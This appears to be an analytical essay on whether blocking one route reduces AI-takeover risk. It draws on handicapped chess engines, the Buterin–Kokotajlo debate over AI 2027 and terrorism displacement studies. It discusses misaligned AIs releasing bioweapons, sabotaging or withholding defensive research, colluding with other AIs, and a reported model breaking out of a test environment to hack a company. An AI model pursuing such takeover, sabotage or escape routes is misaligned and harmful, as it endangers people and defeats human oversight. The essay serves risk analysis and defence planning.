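People often respond to a story about AI takeover by pointing to a step that wouldn't work. Yudkowsky's answer predates his article on blocked strategies and appears in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), where he imagines Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky could predict that Kasparov would win without being able to predict any of his moves. Similarly, someone whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can be fairly sure of arriving without knowing which way the car will turn at each junction. They only need to know that the friend wants to get there, plans well and knows the roads.

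This ignorance of the moves is hard to avoid. Yudkowsky points out that anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as it did. Yampolskiy (2019) claims to have proved that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans. The AI might also know facts that people don't. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century, who might understand cooling a house with river water but wouldn't recognise the sketch as a solution.

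Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes their view that the "one easy call" is that humans who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The book tells a detailed story of how that might lead to disaster, but Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes its caveats that the story is only an example and that nobody can know for sure. Showing that one step of the story is impossible therefore does not refute the book, because the AI probably wouldn't have followed that plan anyway.

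That seems right, but it assumes that the AI would win. Yudkowsky can predict Kasparov's victory because Kasparov usually beats such players when both start with the same pieces. If Kasparov had only a king, the sensible prediction would be that he'd lose, though his moves would be about as hard to guess as before. The first explicit premise in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's critical review of the book, is that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. The difficulty of predicting the AI's moves explains why someone who believes this premise can't say how the AI would do it, but it doesn't help to show that the premise is true.

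Some refutations are also more informative than others. If a takeover story fails because a particular virus wouldn't spread, the AI can use a different virus. But if ten very different stories all fail because the AI needs people to keep the power stations running, that need may be a shared barrier. Anyone proposing an eleventh story would have to explain how the AI manages without those people.

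### Chess with a piece missing

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. The blogger titotal tested the comparison in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* by playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. He puts his rating at about 1100, and the engine's is roughly 3550, which implies that he would win about one game in 1.3 million. When he removed the engine's queen, he won nine games out of ten, mostly by exchanging pieces until too few remained for Stockfish to trick him. When he removed only a rook, he won about 2% of the time.

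A missing piece is like a barrier in one respect, since it rules out every plan that needed the piece and leaves the others open. But Stockfish was a poor test of how well a strong player can adapt. It chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply, and someone rated 1100 usually won't. Developers have since built versions of Leela Chess Zero, another strong engine, that specialise in playing with pieces missing. The table draws on Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) and *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Benjamin's result comes from Blass and Kaufman's thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

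| Human players | Engine starts without | Human thinking time | Engine wins | Draws | Human wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | a knight | minutes | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | a knight | minutes | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | a knight | an hour or more | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Players in the world top 50, from February 2025 | a rook | mostly minutes | 39 | 11 | 9 |
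| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | a rook | 90 minutes or more | 18 | 8 | 5 |

An advantage that is safe against one chess engine may not be safe against the next. Navara and Liang are grandmasters with almost identical ratings. An extra knight was enough for Navara, but nine months later it wasn't enough for Liang against an engine with a network trained for the handicap. In early 2025 Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost to the knight-odds engine by 8.5 points to 0.5 in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura lost another blitz match to it 14–2, and then lost 9.5–4.5 to the version that plays without a rook.

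Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run these engines, says that searching deeper made the engine play worse, because it evaluated its position as hopeless and chose whichever moves would delay defeat longest against a perfect opponent. He says it does better when it looks only a little further ahead than a human can, because it then tries moves that a human is likely to answer wrongly. Matthew Sadler, another grandmaster, likewise thinks that creating tension matters much more in these games than playing the best moves. An AI trying to get around human defences might similarly do well with a plan that has an obvious answer, if the defenders are likely to miss it.

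But the missing pieces still weakened the engine. With all its pieces, it would presumably have won nearly every game in Jerusalem, where the humans had an average rating of 2166. Without a rook, it won 18 of 31 games. If only wins count as success, that is an offset of about 58%, so the missing rook removed roughly two fifths of the engine's chances of winning. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow chess, a player rated about 2400 would break even against the engine without a rook, and one rated about 2600 would break even against it without a knight. Time to think was worth about 600 rating points to strong players.

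Larger handicaps don't guarantee a human win either. The developers offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat an engine that gave up its queen for a knight, and several grandmasters failed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, finished ahead, by 20 to 14. But these games were also blitz, and the developers expect the engine to do noticeably worse with each minute added to the clock.

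It is unclear whether real conflict favours the more intelligent side more than chess does. titotal grants that secrets, new technology and betrayal would all help that side. A chess player also knows from the start that they are in a game, while people might not realise they are in a conflict with an AI. On the other hand, an AI that people caught early could face all the world's armies while still depending on humans for electricity, which is a bigger disadvantage than a missing queen. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post argues that intelligence may matter little in a single contest when events are chaotic, much as a genius can't forecast next year's weather. But chaos would make the AI's first route less reliable as well as its second, so we can't infer much from this argument about how far a barrier would help.

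### Whether intelligence makes up for everything else

Grace doubts that greater intelligence reliably beats other advantages, even outside games. Elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, but they don't run the world. She also thinks humans owe most of their power to sharing what they learn and building on it over generations. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help.

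This casts doubt on whether an AI could take its next-best route. A cleverer plan may still need laboratories, money or people who trust the AI, and the AI might have none of these. Grace points out that humans can choose not to give AI systems property, votes or positions of power.

One reply is that developers might run a great many copies of a superintelligence, which could work together on every step of a plan and share what they learned, so it needn't be like one very clever person. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would easily do better than humans at coordinating and at absorbing what humanity already knows. She also thinks a set of AI systems with the combined ability of a million present-day civilisations could probably take over. So her examples apply mainly to an AI that is somewhat better than humans and has few resources. A barrier that forced such an AI onto a route that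 needed more resources might well stop it.

She also questions whether taking over would be worth the trouble. It would help a little with almost any goal, but it is extremely difficult, and nobody would seriously consider it for most human goals. If an AI could get most of what it wanted by legal means, it might settle for that once its easiest route to takeover was closed, and the diversion rate would be less than 1. The reply is that some goals have no natural limit. An AI that always wanted more resources would lose a great deal by settling, so it would have a reason to try the next route even if that route was much less likely to succeed.

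The argument depends most on the premise that the next-best route is feasible and nearly as good. The real world is complicated enough that there are probably many routes and that nobody can list them, and being better at finding them is part of what it means to be a superintelligence. An AI that sees the barriers in advance may not need several attempts. But no definition of intelligence determines how much worse the second route is than the first. That depends on what the AI already controls, so it is hard to say in general whether Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, or the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo is right in their exchange about defences against a superintelligence. An AI confined to a guarded data centre and watched by people might have one good route and several terrible ones. If it already ran factories and advised governments, it would probably have several good ones.

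## The view that barriers still lower the risk from a misaligned AI

Buterin and Kokotajlo's exchange is about the ending of *AI 2027*, a story by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) about how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. In one version, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races against China and builds superintelligent AI that its managers and the US government wrongly trust. By 2030 an AI called Consensus-1 controls most of the world. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have silently infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill most of the rest.

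Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects to how easily the AI wins in the story, leaving aside whether such an AI would arrive so soon or be misaligned. In the story, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, yet people are about as easy to infect or hack as they were in 2025. He thinks that defenders with advanced AI would have become much stronger too, and argues that neither biological attack, hacking nor persuasion is certain to succeed. The next day Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong with his replies, and several other researchers joined the discussion.

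### Biological attack

Buterin guesses that filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps could cut transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4. Sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can quarantine, might cut it by a factor of 3. Even a crude strengthening of the immune system in the nose and lungs might cut it by another factor of 1.5. These factors multiply to 18, and Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

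Whether this is true depends on the disease's reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak dies out if defences push the number below 1. For measles in a population without immunity, the usual estimates are 12 to 18. If the true figure is 15, an 18-fold cut lowers it to 0.83 and the outbreak dies out, while a tenfold cut leaves it at 1.5 and the outbreak grows. So Buterin is right about measles near the top of his range but wrong at the bottom.

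Multiplying the factors also works only if each defence reaches everyone. Suppose clean air covers only the buildings that account for 80% of infections. Transmission in those buildings falls to a quarter, but total transmission falls only to 40% of its original level, a factor of 2.5 instead of 4. The combined cut is then about 11-fold, which is too small to stop measles from spreading. Viliam, a commenter on LessWrong, guessed that fewer than 1% of people would prepare at all, and that the AI could make preparing look foolish. Buterin answers that if the world's strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put lamps and filters in people's buildings.

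Pushing the reproduction number below 1 would help a great deal even if the AI released its virus in many cities at once. At 0.83, each person the AI infected directly would lead to about six cases in all, counting the first. To infect eight billion people, the AI would have to infect more than a billion directly. Pandemics are so dangerous because a virus, unlike a bomb, keeps spreading after its release, and this virus would have lost much of that advantage.

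But an AI might design something more contagious than measles, and Buterin concedes that his biological argument does not cover two other weapons in the story, mosquito-sized drones and mirror life. Mirror life consists of organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary ones, and immune systems might fail to recognise it. He doubts that either weapon could kill everyone suddenly, and thinks it is easier to see how people would defend themselves against them.

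### Hacking and persuasion

Buterin admits being more optimistic about computer security than most experts. If only an attacker has a superintelligent program for finding bugs, the attacker will find plenty. But developers with equally good programs can find the bugs before releasing the code. He expects some flaws to survive in software that nobody bothers to secure, and where people haven't worked out exactly what they want a program to do. He doesn't think either exception covers the systems that keep people alive. If a hundred million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed can't write secure code for those systems, he adds, superintelligence must be much weaker than it is in the story.

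That is a good reply to someone who accepts the story, but it describes where computer security might end up, and an AI could attack before then. His evidence that code is getting safer is a trend in bug rates from a survey he had an AI tool compile. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo recorded in July 2026, covers a case in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, using flaws the defenders had not already found.

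An AI might also persuade people that they don't need defences. Buterin would give everyone an AI that runs on their own device, is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an AI that is only slightly less intelligent. He doubts that everyone could have one by 2030, but thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

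Yudkowsky asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it before the problem appeared. His point about timing is fair, since companies often release a product years before anyone makes a defence against its misuse. Kokotajlo made the more basic objection that, in the story, nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The Chinese company DeepCent may have systems strong enough to serve as analysers, but it has raced as hard as OpenBrain and its AIs are misaligned too. American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese analyser anyway.

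### What the defences depend on

Buterin says his countermeasures would protect more than a few hobbyists only under three conditions. Local authorities, whether human or AI, must control physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of those authorities. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once. And it must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

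These conditions matter more than whether transmission falls tenfold or twentyfold, because many defences could fail together if one condition fails. Even if each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all three would hold only 51% of the time. An AI that controlled the police, or could hack every city, would also find nearly every other route easier. The conditions are therefore close to being shared barriers, and much of Buterin's case for air filters and vaccines depends on keeping them in place.

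### Deterrence

Buterin argues that the defences could help even if they couldn't defeat the AI, because "a high probability of an attack even partially failing" would discourage an AI that already has a powerful position in the world from attacking.

Suppose an AI values taking over at 100, its present position at 60, and a failed attack at 0. It will attack only if its chance of success is above 60%. A barrier that lowers its best chance from 90% to 87% won't deter it, but one that lowers it to 55% will, and the risk of takeover then falls from 90% to zero. The diversion rate is also zero, even though the AI still has a route with a 55% chance of working.

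The result depends on what the AI stands to lose. If it expects people to replace it next month, it has little reason to protect its present position and may attack even with a 10% chance of success. It may also lose very little if the attack fails. Kokotajlo accepts that Buterin's conditions might prevent a sudden extermination, but not that they would stop Consensus-1 from winning the war afterwards. France could protect its power grid from superintelligent hackers and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China. He agrees that real events would probably be messier than his story, but thinks that once a company and its government trust a deceptive superintelligence, it has both greater skill and the stronger position. In the chess games against engines with missing pieces, by contrast, the human started with more material.

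This reply seems right for an AI that already controls most of the world's factories. The prospect of a partly failed pandemic would not deter such an AI much, because it could kill the survivors with drones. Deterrence requires people, or other AIs, who would survive the first attack and could then do the attacker serious damage.

### Delay and exposure

Blocking an AI's fastest route to catastrophe may force it to acquire a factory, a new weapon or a general's trust, which would take time. The delay helps whichever side gains more strength in the meantime. Consensus-1 would benefit because its factories are multiplying.

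*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, describes the opposite case. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, have spread through the armed forces of many countries and have biological weapons, but put their chance of a takeover at only 10%. They could gather more resources by waiting, but an aligned AI called Elara-3 has more computing power and would soon be far ahead of them. So they offer to leave Earth alone in return for three quarters of the rest of the universe, and Elara-3 and the White House accept.

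The defences work in that story in the sense that the AIs settle instead of attacking, although humanity loses a great deal. The story is only evidence of what its writers find plausible. Kokotajlo found the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, but said that similar things often happen in the crisis simulations his group runs.

A slower plan also gives people more chances to notice it. The AI has to keep up its lies for longer, and it may make mistakes with methods it has never tried. Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, noted that misaligned AIs would have to stop people from discovering a reliable way to test whether an AI is aligned. He thought a superintelligence could probably do this, but that the need to do so might seriously constrain an AI only somewhat better than humans.

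A barrier can be valuable even when the next route is nearly as good as the first, if the next route takes longer or is more likely to be discovered. In the earlier example of an AI with 20 routes, closing 12 of them lowered its chance of success only from 90% to about 87%. Suppose the replacement route also takes a year longer, and in each month of that year people have a 5% chance of discovering the plan and shutting the AI down. The AI then has a 54% chance of getting through the year undiscovered, so its overall chance of success is about 47%. An AI that valued its present position at 60 would then not attack. But if the AI runs the monitoring, the monthly chance of discovery may be close to zero, and the barrier would again lower its chance of success by only about three percentage points.

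### Whether the AI would build the defences against itself

Kokotajlo grants that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy, including biological weapons, if a rival company had a friendly superintelligence to help. But he fears that a stronger AI would sabotage the defenders' countermeasures or, as in the argument about going around barriers, think of a strategy they had missed.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, took the worry about sabotage further. He argued that in the story, AI systems would be inventing all the new defensive technology by 2030, and the best of them would be allied with one another. If a vaccine or a filter stood in the way of a takeover, they could fail to invent it or invent a version that doesn't work.

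Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, thought people could catch AIs withholding good ideas for defences. OpenBrain's staff could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for 50. If the experts suggested an excellent idea that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence that it was holding back, and the staff could train it to stop. He admitted that OpenBrain probably wouldn't go to so much trouble and it was unclear how much it would help.

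Kokotajlo replied by comparing such an AI to OpenAI. Many people, he argued, would like OpenAI to invest in corporate governance that keeps power from concentrating in a few hands. OpenAI doesn't do most of what outside experts would recommend, but people don't agree that this proves bad intentions, so nothing happens. An AI could similarly run a showy programme of defensive projects that left out the few that mattered.

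Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought the comparison favoured Davidson. He argued that OpenAI would probably change if the US government and most of civil society demanded it, and that a company has at least that much power over its own AI. Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI and wanted the defences. He had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few junior employees who didn't. Their remaining disagreement was largely about whether the people in charge would look for sabotage, since both more or less accepted that people who look for it can catch it.

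Davidson's test should work best on defences that people already understand. Engineers can release a harmless tracer in a room and measure how much of it a filter removes, whichever AI designed the filter. They would find it much harder to check one of Buterin's more futuristic ideas, a wearable device that prints medicines and injects them when it detects a new germ. Demski's objection is therefore weaker against the simplest defences on Buterin's list, especially if people install them before they hand their research over to AI.

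Davidson also argued that a trustworthy AI could be six months behind the leader and still protect people, because an AI takeover and the physical infrastructure for it would take years to roll out. Kokotajlo thought a six-month lag was probably too long. Slow construction would delay an army of robots, but it would also delay installing air filters in millions of buildings, and a virus needs much less construction than either. So Davidson's point is stronger for attacks that need a lot of industry than for a pandemic.

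### Several misaligned AIs

Buterin's argument relies on the second-strongest AI being willing to help. Finnveden thought that several superintelligences, if all were misaligned, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Demski doubted that having even hundreds of AI companies would solve this, since they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

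Davidson asked why the AIs would ally with each other rather than with some group of humans. Only one AI would need to inform on the others to expose the plot. People could also make more believable offers, because they have courts and contracts they are committed to upholding, whereas an AI planning a coup is already breaking the law and lying. He compared the plotting AIs to revolutionaries who turn on one another after winning.

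Like a large terrorist network, a group of plotting AIs would run the risk that any member could inform on the rest. If five AIs each had an independent 10% chance of informing, the plot would stay secret only 59% of the time. But AIs with nearly the same training might well all make the same choice, so five of them may be little more likely to produce an informer than one.

Finnveden favoured offering deals to AIs but didn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover. Even if offering a large share of all future resources would be enough, he thought there was a less than 50% chance that humans would credibly make that offer. He also expected that people would eventually be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth about the others. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought any such deal would be worthless because people couldn't enforce it against a superintelligence that no longer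 needed them. Davidson replied to Finnveden that an AI might not need a large share if each extra unit of resources was worth less to it than the last. Finnveden agreed, but he was worried about AIs that don't value extra resources less as they gain more.

The AIs would also have trouble trusting each other. In AI Futures Project's scenario with Agent-4, the first two misaligned AIs merge their operations and run copies of both throughout DeepCent, so that neither can seize power alone. This keeps them honest with each other only while they depend on each other about equally.

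### How concentrated power is, and whether anyone has a trustworthy AI

Kokotajlo and Buterin agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both oppose building a single dominant AI and hoping it is aligned, and both want to slow the arrival of superintelligence. Kokotajlo also accepted that a later arrival would give people more time to build defences. He doesn't say that filters or secure code would fail against an AI of ordinary strength.

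Buterin and Kokotajlo differ mainly in how they picture the world at the moment of attack. Buterin imagines many countries and companies with advanced AI, at least some of it trustworthy and not far behind the leader. Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to have merged with their rivals or driven them out of business by then. He said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the most advanced AI, even while progress was at its fastest. But he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. If he is right, a company that made its AI trustworthy would fall too far behind to help, and Buterin's second-strongest AI would be either misaligned or too weak.

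In one scenario, two rivals begin 2027 only a month behind OpenBrain, and one of them produces an aligned AI, Elara-3. The author says this happens partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. He also thinks that if Agent-4 and Deep-2 had had longer before Elara-3 overtook them, they would have exploited whichever field most favoured attackers and eventually taken over. So even an aligned rival needs to overtake misaligned AIs quickly, and strong defences in biology, computer security and persuasion might not be enough if a fourth field is left undefended.

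People can partly choose how concentrated power becomes, and by 2026 Kokotajlo was trying to bring about a world closer to the one Buterin describes. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the plan, AI companies would publish their research, several companies in several countries would reach similar levels of ability, and independently trained AIs would monitor one another. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says a small fraction of the economic gains would pay for defensive technology. Independent training partly answers Demski, since it might produce AIs that don't all fail in the same way. Buterin (2026), in *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, likewise objected to a future of vast data centres that are all copies of the same thing.

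Kokotajlo still seems less confident than Buterin in defences themselves. In the 2025 discussion he said that offence generally beats defence in AI, and in the 2026 interview he singled out biological weapons as a case where it may do so. He would rather make sure the most powerful AIs are trustworthy than equip everyone to defend against them. Davidson worries that a long slowdown would let computer chips pile up, so AI would advance even faster than before if the deal collapsed. The plan's answer is to destroy the data centres built since the deal. The plan puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at 5% to 20%.

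## How far terrorists have switched methods when one was blocked

Researchers have measured how terrorists and ordinary criminals respond to barriers, which nobody can yet do for a superintelligence. Their results look contradictory. Economists who studied airport metal detectors found that other kinds of attack rose about as much as hijackings fell. Criminologists who studied security fences, police patrols and similar measures usually found little switching, and sometimes a fall in crimes the measures didn't target.

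### Metal detectors and embassy walls

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years, but he counted only hijackings, so he couldn't tell whether would-be hijackers had turned to something else.

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) compared several kinds of attack using quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988. After airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside hostage, rose. When the United States fortified its embassies, barricade missions fell in the long run and assassinations rose. In *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Bocchino explains that terrorists began to attack embassy staff outside the grounds.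 She also reports Enders's view that hijackers switched one for one to kidnapping and other hostage-taking, so metal detectors changed the number of hijackings but not the total number of terrorist incidents.

Incidents involving diplomats, however, fell along with hijackings after 1973, as economists would expect if the two were complements.

The method behind these results is called vector autoregression with intervention analysis. It predicts the number of each kind of attack in a quarter from the numbers of every kind in earlier quarters, and then adds a term for the new policy. A stripped-down equation for kidnappings might be:

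kidnappings this quarter = a + b × (kidnappings last quarter) + c × (hijackings last quarter) + D × (1 once airports have metal detectors, 0 before)

D is the immediate effect of the metal detectors. If D is 2, b is 0.5 and c is zero, there are two extra kidnappings in the first quarter. Half of each quarter's increase carries over into the next, so there are three extra kidnappings in the second quarter and three and a half in the third. The increase eventually settles at 2 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 4 per quarter. This is why such studies report both short-run and long-run effects.

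The method is good at detecting whether the number of attacks changed around the time of a new policy, but it can't identify who carried them out. The counts would look the same whether hijackers had switched to kidnapping or had stopped while unrelated kidnappers became more active. The equations also can't separate the effect of metal detectors from the effects of other lasting changes that began around the same time. In February 1973, for example, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, many of whom had been heading for Cuba. If kidnapping was going to become more common in the 1970s anyway, the model could count part of that rise as switching.

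### Five studies of one event

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism for evidence about which policies work. Leaving aside medical research, they found only seven studies with reasonably rigorous methods. Five of these looked at airport security, and pooling them gave these results:

| Outcome | Average change per period | 95% confidence interval |
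|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | −6.25 | −8.79 to −3.14 |
| Other attacks | +6.75 | +3.68 to +9.82 |
| All findings together | −0.96 | −2.91 to +1.00 |

The last row averages separate findings, some about hijackings, some about other hostage-taking, and some about attacks in which people died, so it doesn't show that the total number of attacks stayed the same. If hijackings fell by 6 while kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions each rose by 6, the average of those four findings would be +3, but the total would have risen by 12. The categories also overlap, because a kidnapping that ends in a death can count as both a kidnapping and a fatal attack. The pooled figures support the claim that other attacks rose as hijackings fell, but they don't show that the switch was one for one.

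Lum and colleagues say the pooling is only illustrative. One study counted attacks by month and others by quarter, so a "period" is not the same length in every study. They also warn that the findings are not independent, which makes the real uncertainty larger than the intervals show.

Four of the five studies, all except Landes's, have Enders, Sandler or their co-author Jon Cauley among their authors and use much the same records of attacks. One covers 1968 to 1979, two cover 1968 to 1988 and one covers 1970 to 1996. For example, Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, found fewer hijackings and more of other kinds of hostage-taking, and Enders and Sandler found the same three years later with data from the same years. The four studies are therefore closer to one measurement of what happened after 1973 than to four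 separate ones.

The evidence of switching is weaker for embassies. Lum and colleagues pooled the findings on fortifying embassies and protecting diplomats. They found an average change of −0.45 attacks, which was not statistically significant, and no clear pattern in which kinds of attack rose or fell.

The seven studies did not test freezing terrorists' funds, Enders's preferred alternative to defending targets. They did test military retaliation, and the pooled estimate was about 15 more attacks per period soon after the American air raid on Libya in 1986, with no clear long-term effect. We can't infer much from this about freezing funds, but striking terrorists directly was evidently not a sure way to avoid the problems of defence.

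### Following the groups that attacked aircraft

In *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, Hsu and Apel (2015) studied only groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed metal detectors, since only groups that might have attacked aircraft could have switched in response to them. Using the Global Terrorism Database, which researchers compile largely from news reports, they found both displacement (more attacks of other kinds) and diffusion of benefits (fewer attacks of other kinds), depending on the method of attack, the target and the weapon.

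This is a better test of switching than worldwide totals because it leaves out kidnappers who never had anything to do with aircraft. However, the database begins in 1970, so it has only about three years of earlier attacks to compare with all the later ones. Hsu and Apel's mixed result makes it unlikely that these groups moved all their effort from hijacking to the next method, but it is compatible with a good deal of switching.

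### The West Bank Barrier

In 2002, during the Second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising, Israel began building fences and walls to stop suicide bombers from leaving the West Bank. About 500 of the planned 560 kilometres were in operation by the end of 2009. *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism* (Perry, Apel and colleagues, 2016) used Israel Security Agency records to study 17,706 attacks by Palestinians from the West Bank between 1999 and 2011, including 125 suicide bombings.

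Suicide bombings in Israel had nearly stopped by early 2005, when only half of the barrier was complete, and there were none in the last years of the study. Perry and colleagues found no increase in attacks near the sections that Israel hadn't built yet, where bombers and other attackers could have gone round the barrier. This was true even near the southernmost section, where building never started. Attackers also didn't turn to Israeli targets on the Palestinian side, where attacks and deaths fell about as much as in Israel. The researchers interpret this as an unusually large "diffusion of benefits", meaning that the barrier also reduced attacks in places it didn't protect.

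They suggest that the barrier demoralised terrorists who had been killing Israelis almost with impunity. But it also came with patrols, checkpoints and raids on both sides, which left the groups less time and fewer people to plan attacks of any kind. To that extent, it was a shared barrier, and some of the fall on the Palestinian side was probably a direct effect of the raids. Perry and colleagues think it would be a mistake to try to separate the barrier from the security operations around it.

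The barrier's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of other events in 2002. The Israeli army moved into the main West Bank cities that spring, almost exactly when the statistical model begins to measure the barrier's effect. Suicide bombings started to fall before any section of the barrier was in operation. Perry and colleagues call this an anticipatory benefit, but bombings would also have fallen early if the army had caused much of the decline.

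The model's estimates of the size of the barrier's effects are not reliable either. Taken literally, its coefficients imply that the completed barrier reduced deaths in Israel by about 185 a quarter, when the average before construction was 17. The estimated long-term effect on the number of attacks is close to zero, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a large rise or a large fall. The near-disappearance of suicide bombings is much more convincing than either estimate.

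The section around Jerusalem was an exception. Attacks there increased over the long term, with many more stabbings and petrol bombs. About 250,000 Palestinians lived in and around the city. Many of them could move freely within Israel, and such attacks needed no special equipment. Perry and colleagues doubt that these were the people who had organised the suicide bombings, so they call the change "adaptation" rather than displacement. If they are right, these attacks don't count towards the diversion rate, which covers only the blocked attackers. But if the barrier somehow led other people to take up stabbing, the harm they did would still reduce the barrier's benefit.

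Some evidence suggests that the blocked attackers wanted to switch. Amjad Abidi, who led the militant group Islamic Jihad in Jenin, told Israeli interrogators that the barrier had forced him and a partner to change targets, and that they would have had to think of other ways to attack if Israel had finished it. The security agency's records also show no fall in specific warnings of attacks between 1999 and 2009. So attackers seem to have remained willing but found it harder to carry out attacks as deadly as before.

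### Burglary, policing and the years after 2001

There are many more studies of ordinary crime than of terrorism. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier, such as better building security. Displacement appeared in 26% of the evaluations' 574 separate checks for side effects, and diffusion of benefits in 27%. Of the 102 evaluations, 68 found no displacement. In the 13 evaluations where the amounts could be compared, less crime was usually displaced than prevented.

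Those percentages measure how often displacement appeared, not how much crime moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and recommends using the figures only as a general guide.

Later reviews agree with Guerette and Bowers. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues concluded in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (2011) that when police concentrate on small areas, crime nearby is more likely to fall than to rise. *Displacement of Crime and Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also reports that displacement was uncommon. But counting burglaries in the surrounding streets doesn't show whether burglars have switched to fraud.

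Terrorism after 2001 offers another test, this time of whether attacks shift over much greater distances. If tighter security inside the United States had moved attacks abroad, American targets in other countries should have suffered more of them. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, applied the same general type of model as Enders and Sandler to attacks from 1994 to 2013 and found that attacks on American targets fell both inside the United States and abroad. They argue that most foreign groups hostile to the United States are occupied with local conflicts and have never been able to attack far from home. Better American security therefore blocked little that these groups were doing, so they had no reason to attack more elsewhere.

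Yet the attacks that remained were deadlier. *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2020) found that the share of attacks on American targets abroad that killed someone rose from 23% to about 64%. After a rise that large, the total number of attacks would have to fall by more than 64% for there to be fewer fatal ones. Excluding Iraq and Afghanistan, where American troops were at war, the share rose by about 18 percentage points. It did not change significantly for other countries' targets. The researchers blame American counterterrorism for the change, but that included wars and raids as well as defences, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the defences. Hsu and McDowall had found in an earlier study, described in the University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?*, that attacks on better-protected aviation and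 diplomatic targets had not become deadlier.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement is about which alternatives researchers looked at. According to Perry and colleagues, hijackers in the 1970s mainly wanted to force specific concessions from a government. Kidnappings and barricade missions also provide hostages to bargain with, and these attacks rose. Blowing up an airliner kills the hostages, and Perry and colleagues report no sign that hijackers switched to it, even though the targets were the same planes. This fits Cornish and Clarke's account of crime, in which attackers are more likely to switch to a method that suits the same purpose and skills.

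Enders and Sandler may have overestimated switching, because unrelated growth in terrorism can look like switching in worldwide totals. The criminologists may have underestimated it, since local studies can miss people who move far away or take up a different kind of crime.

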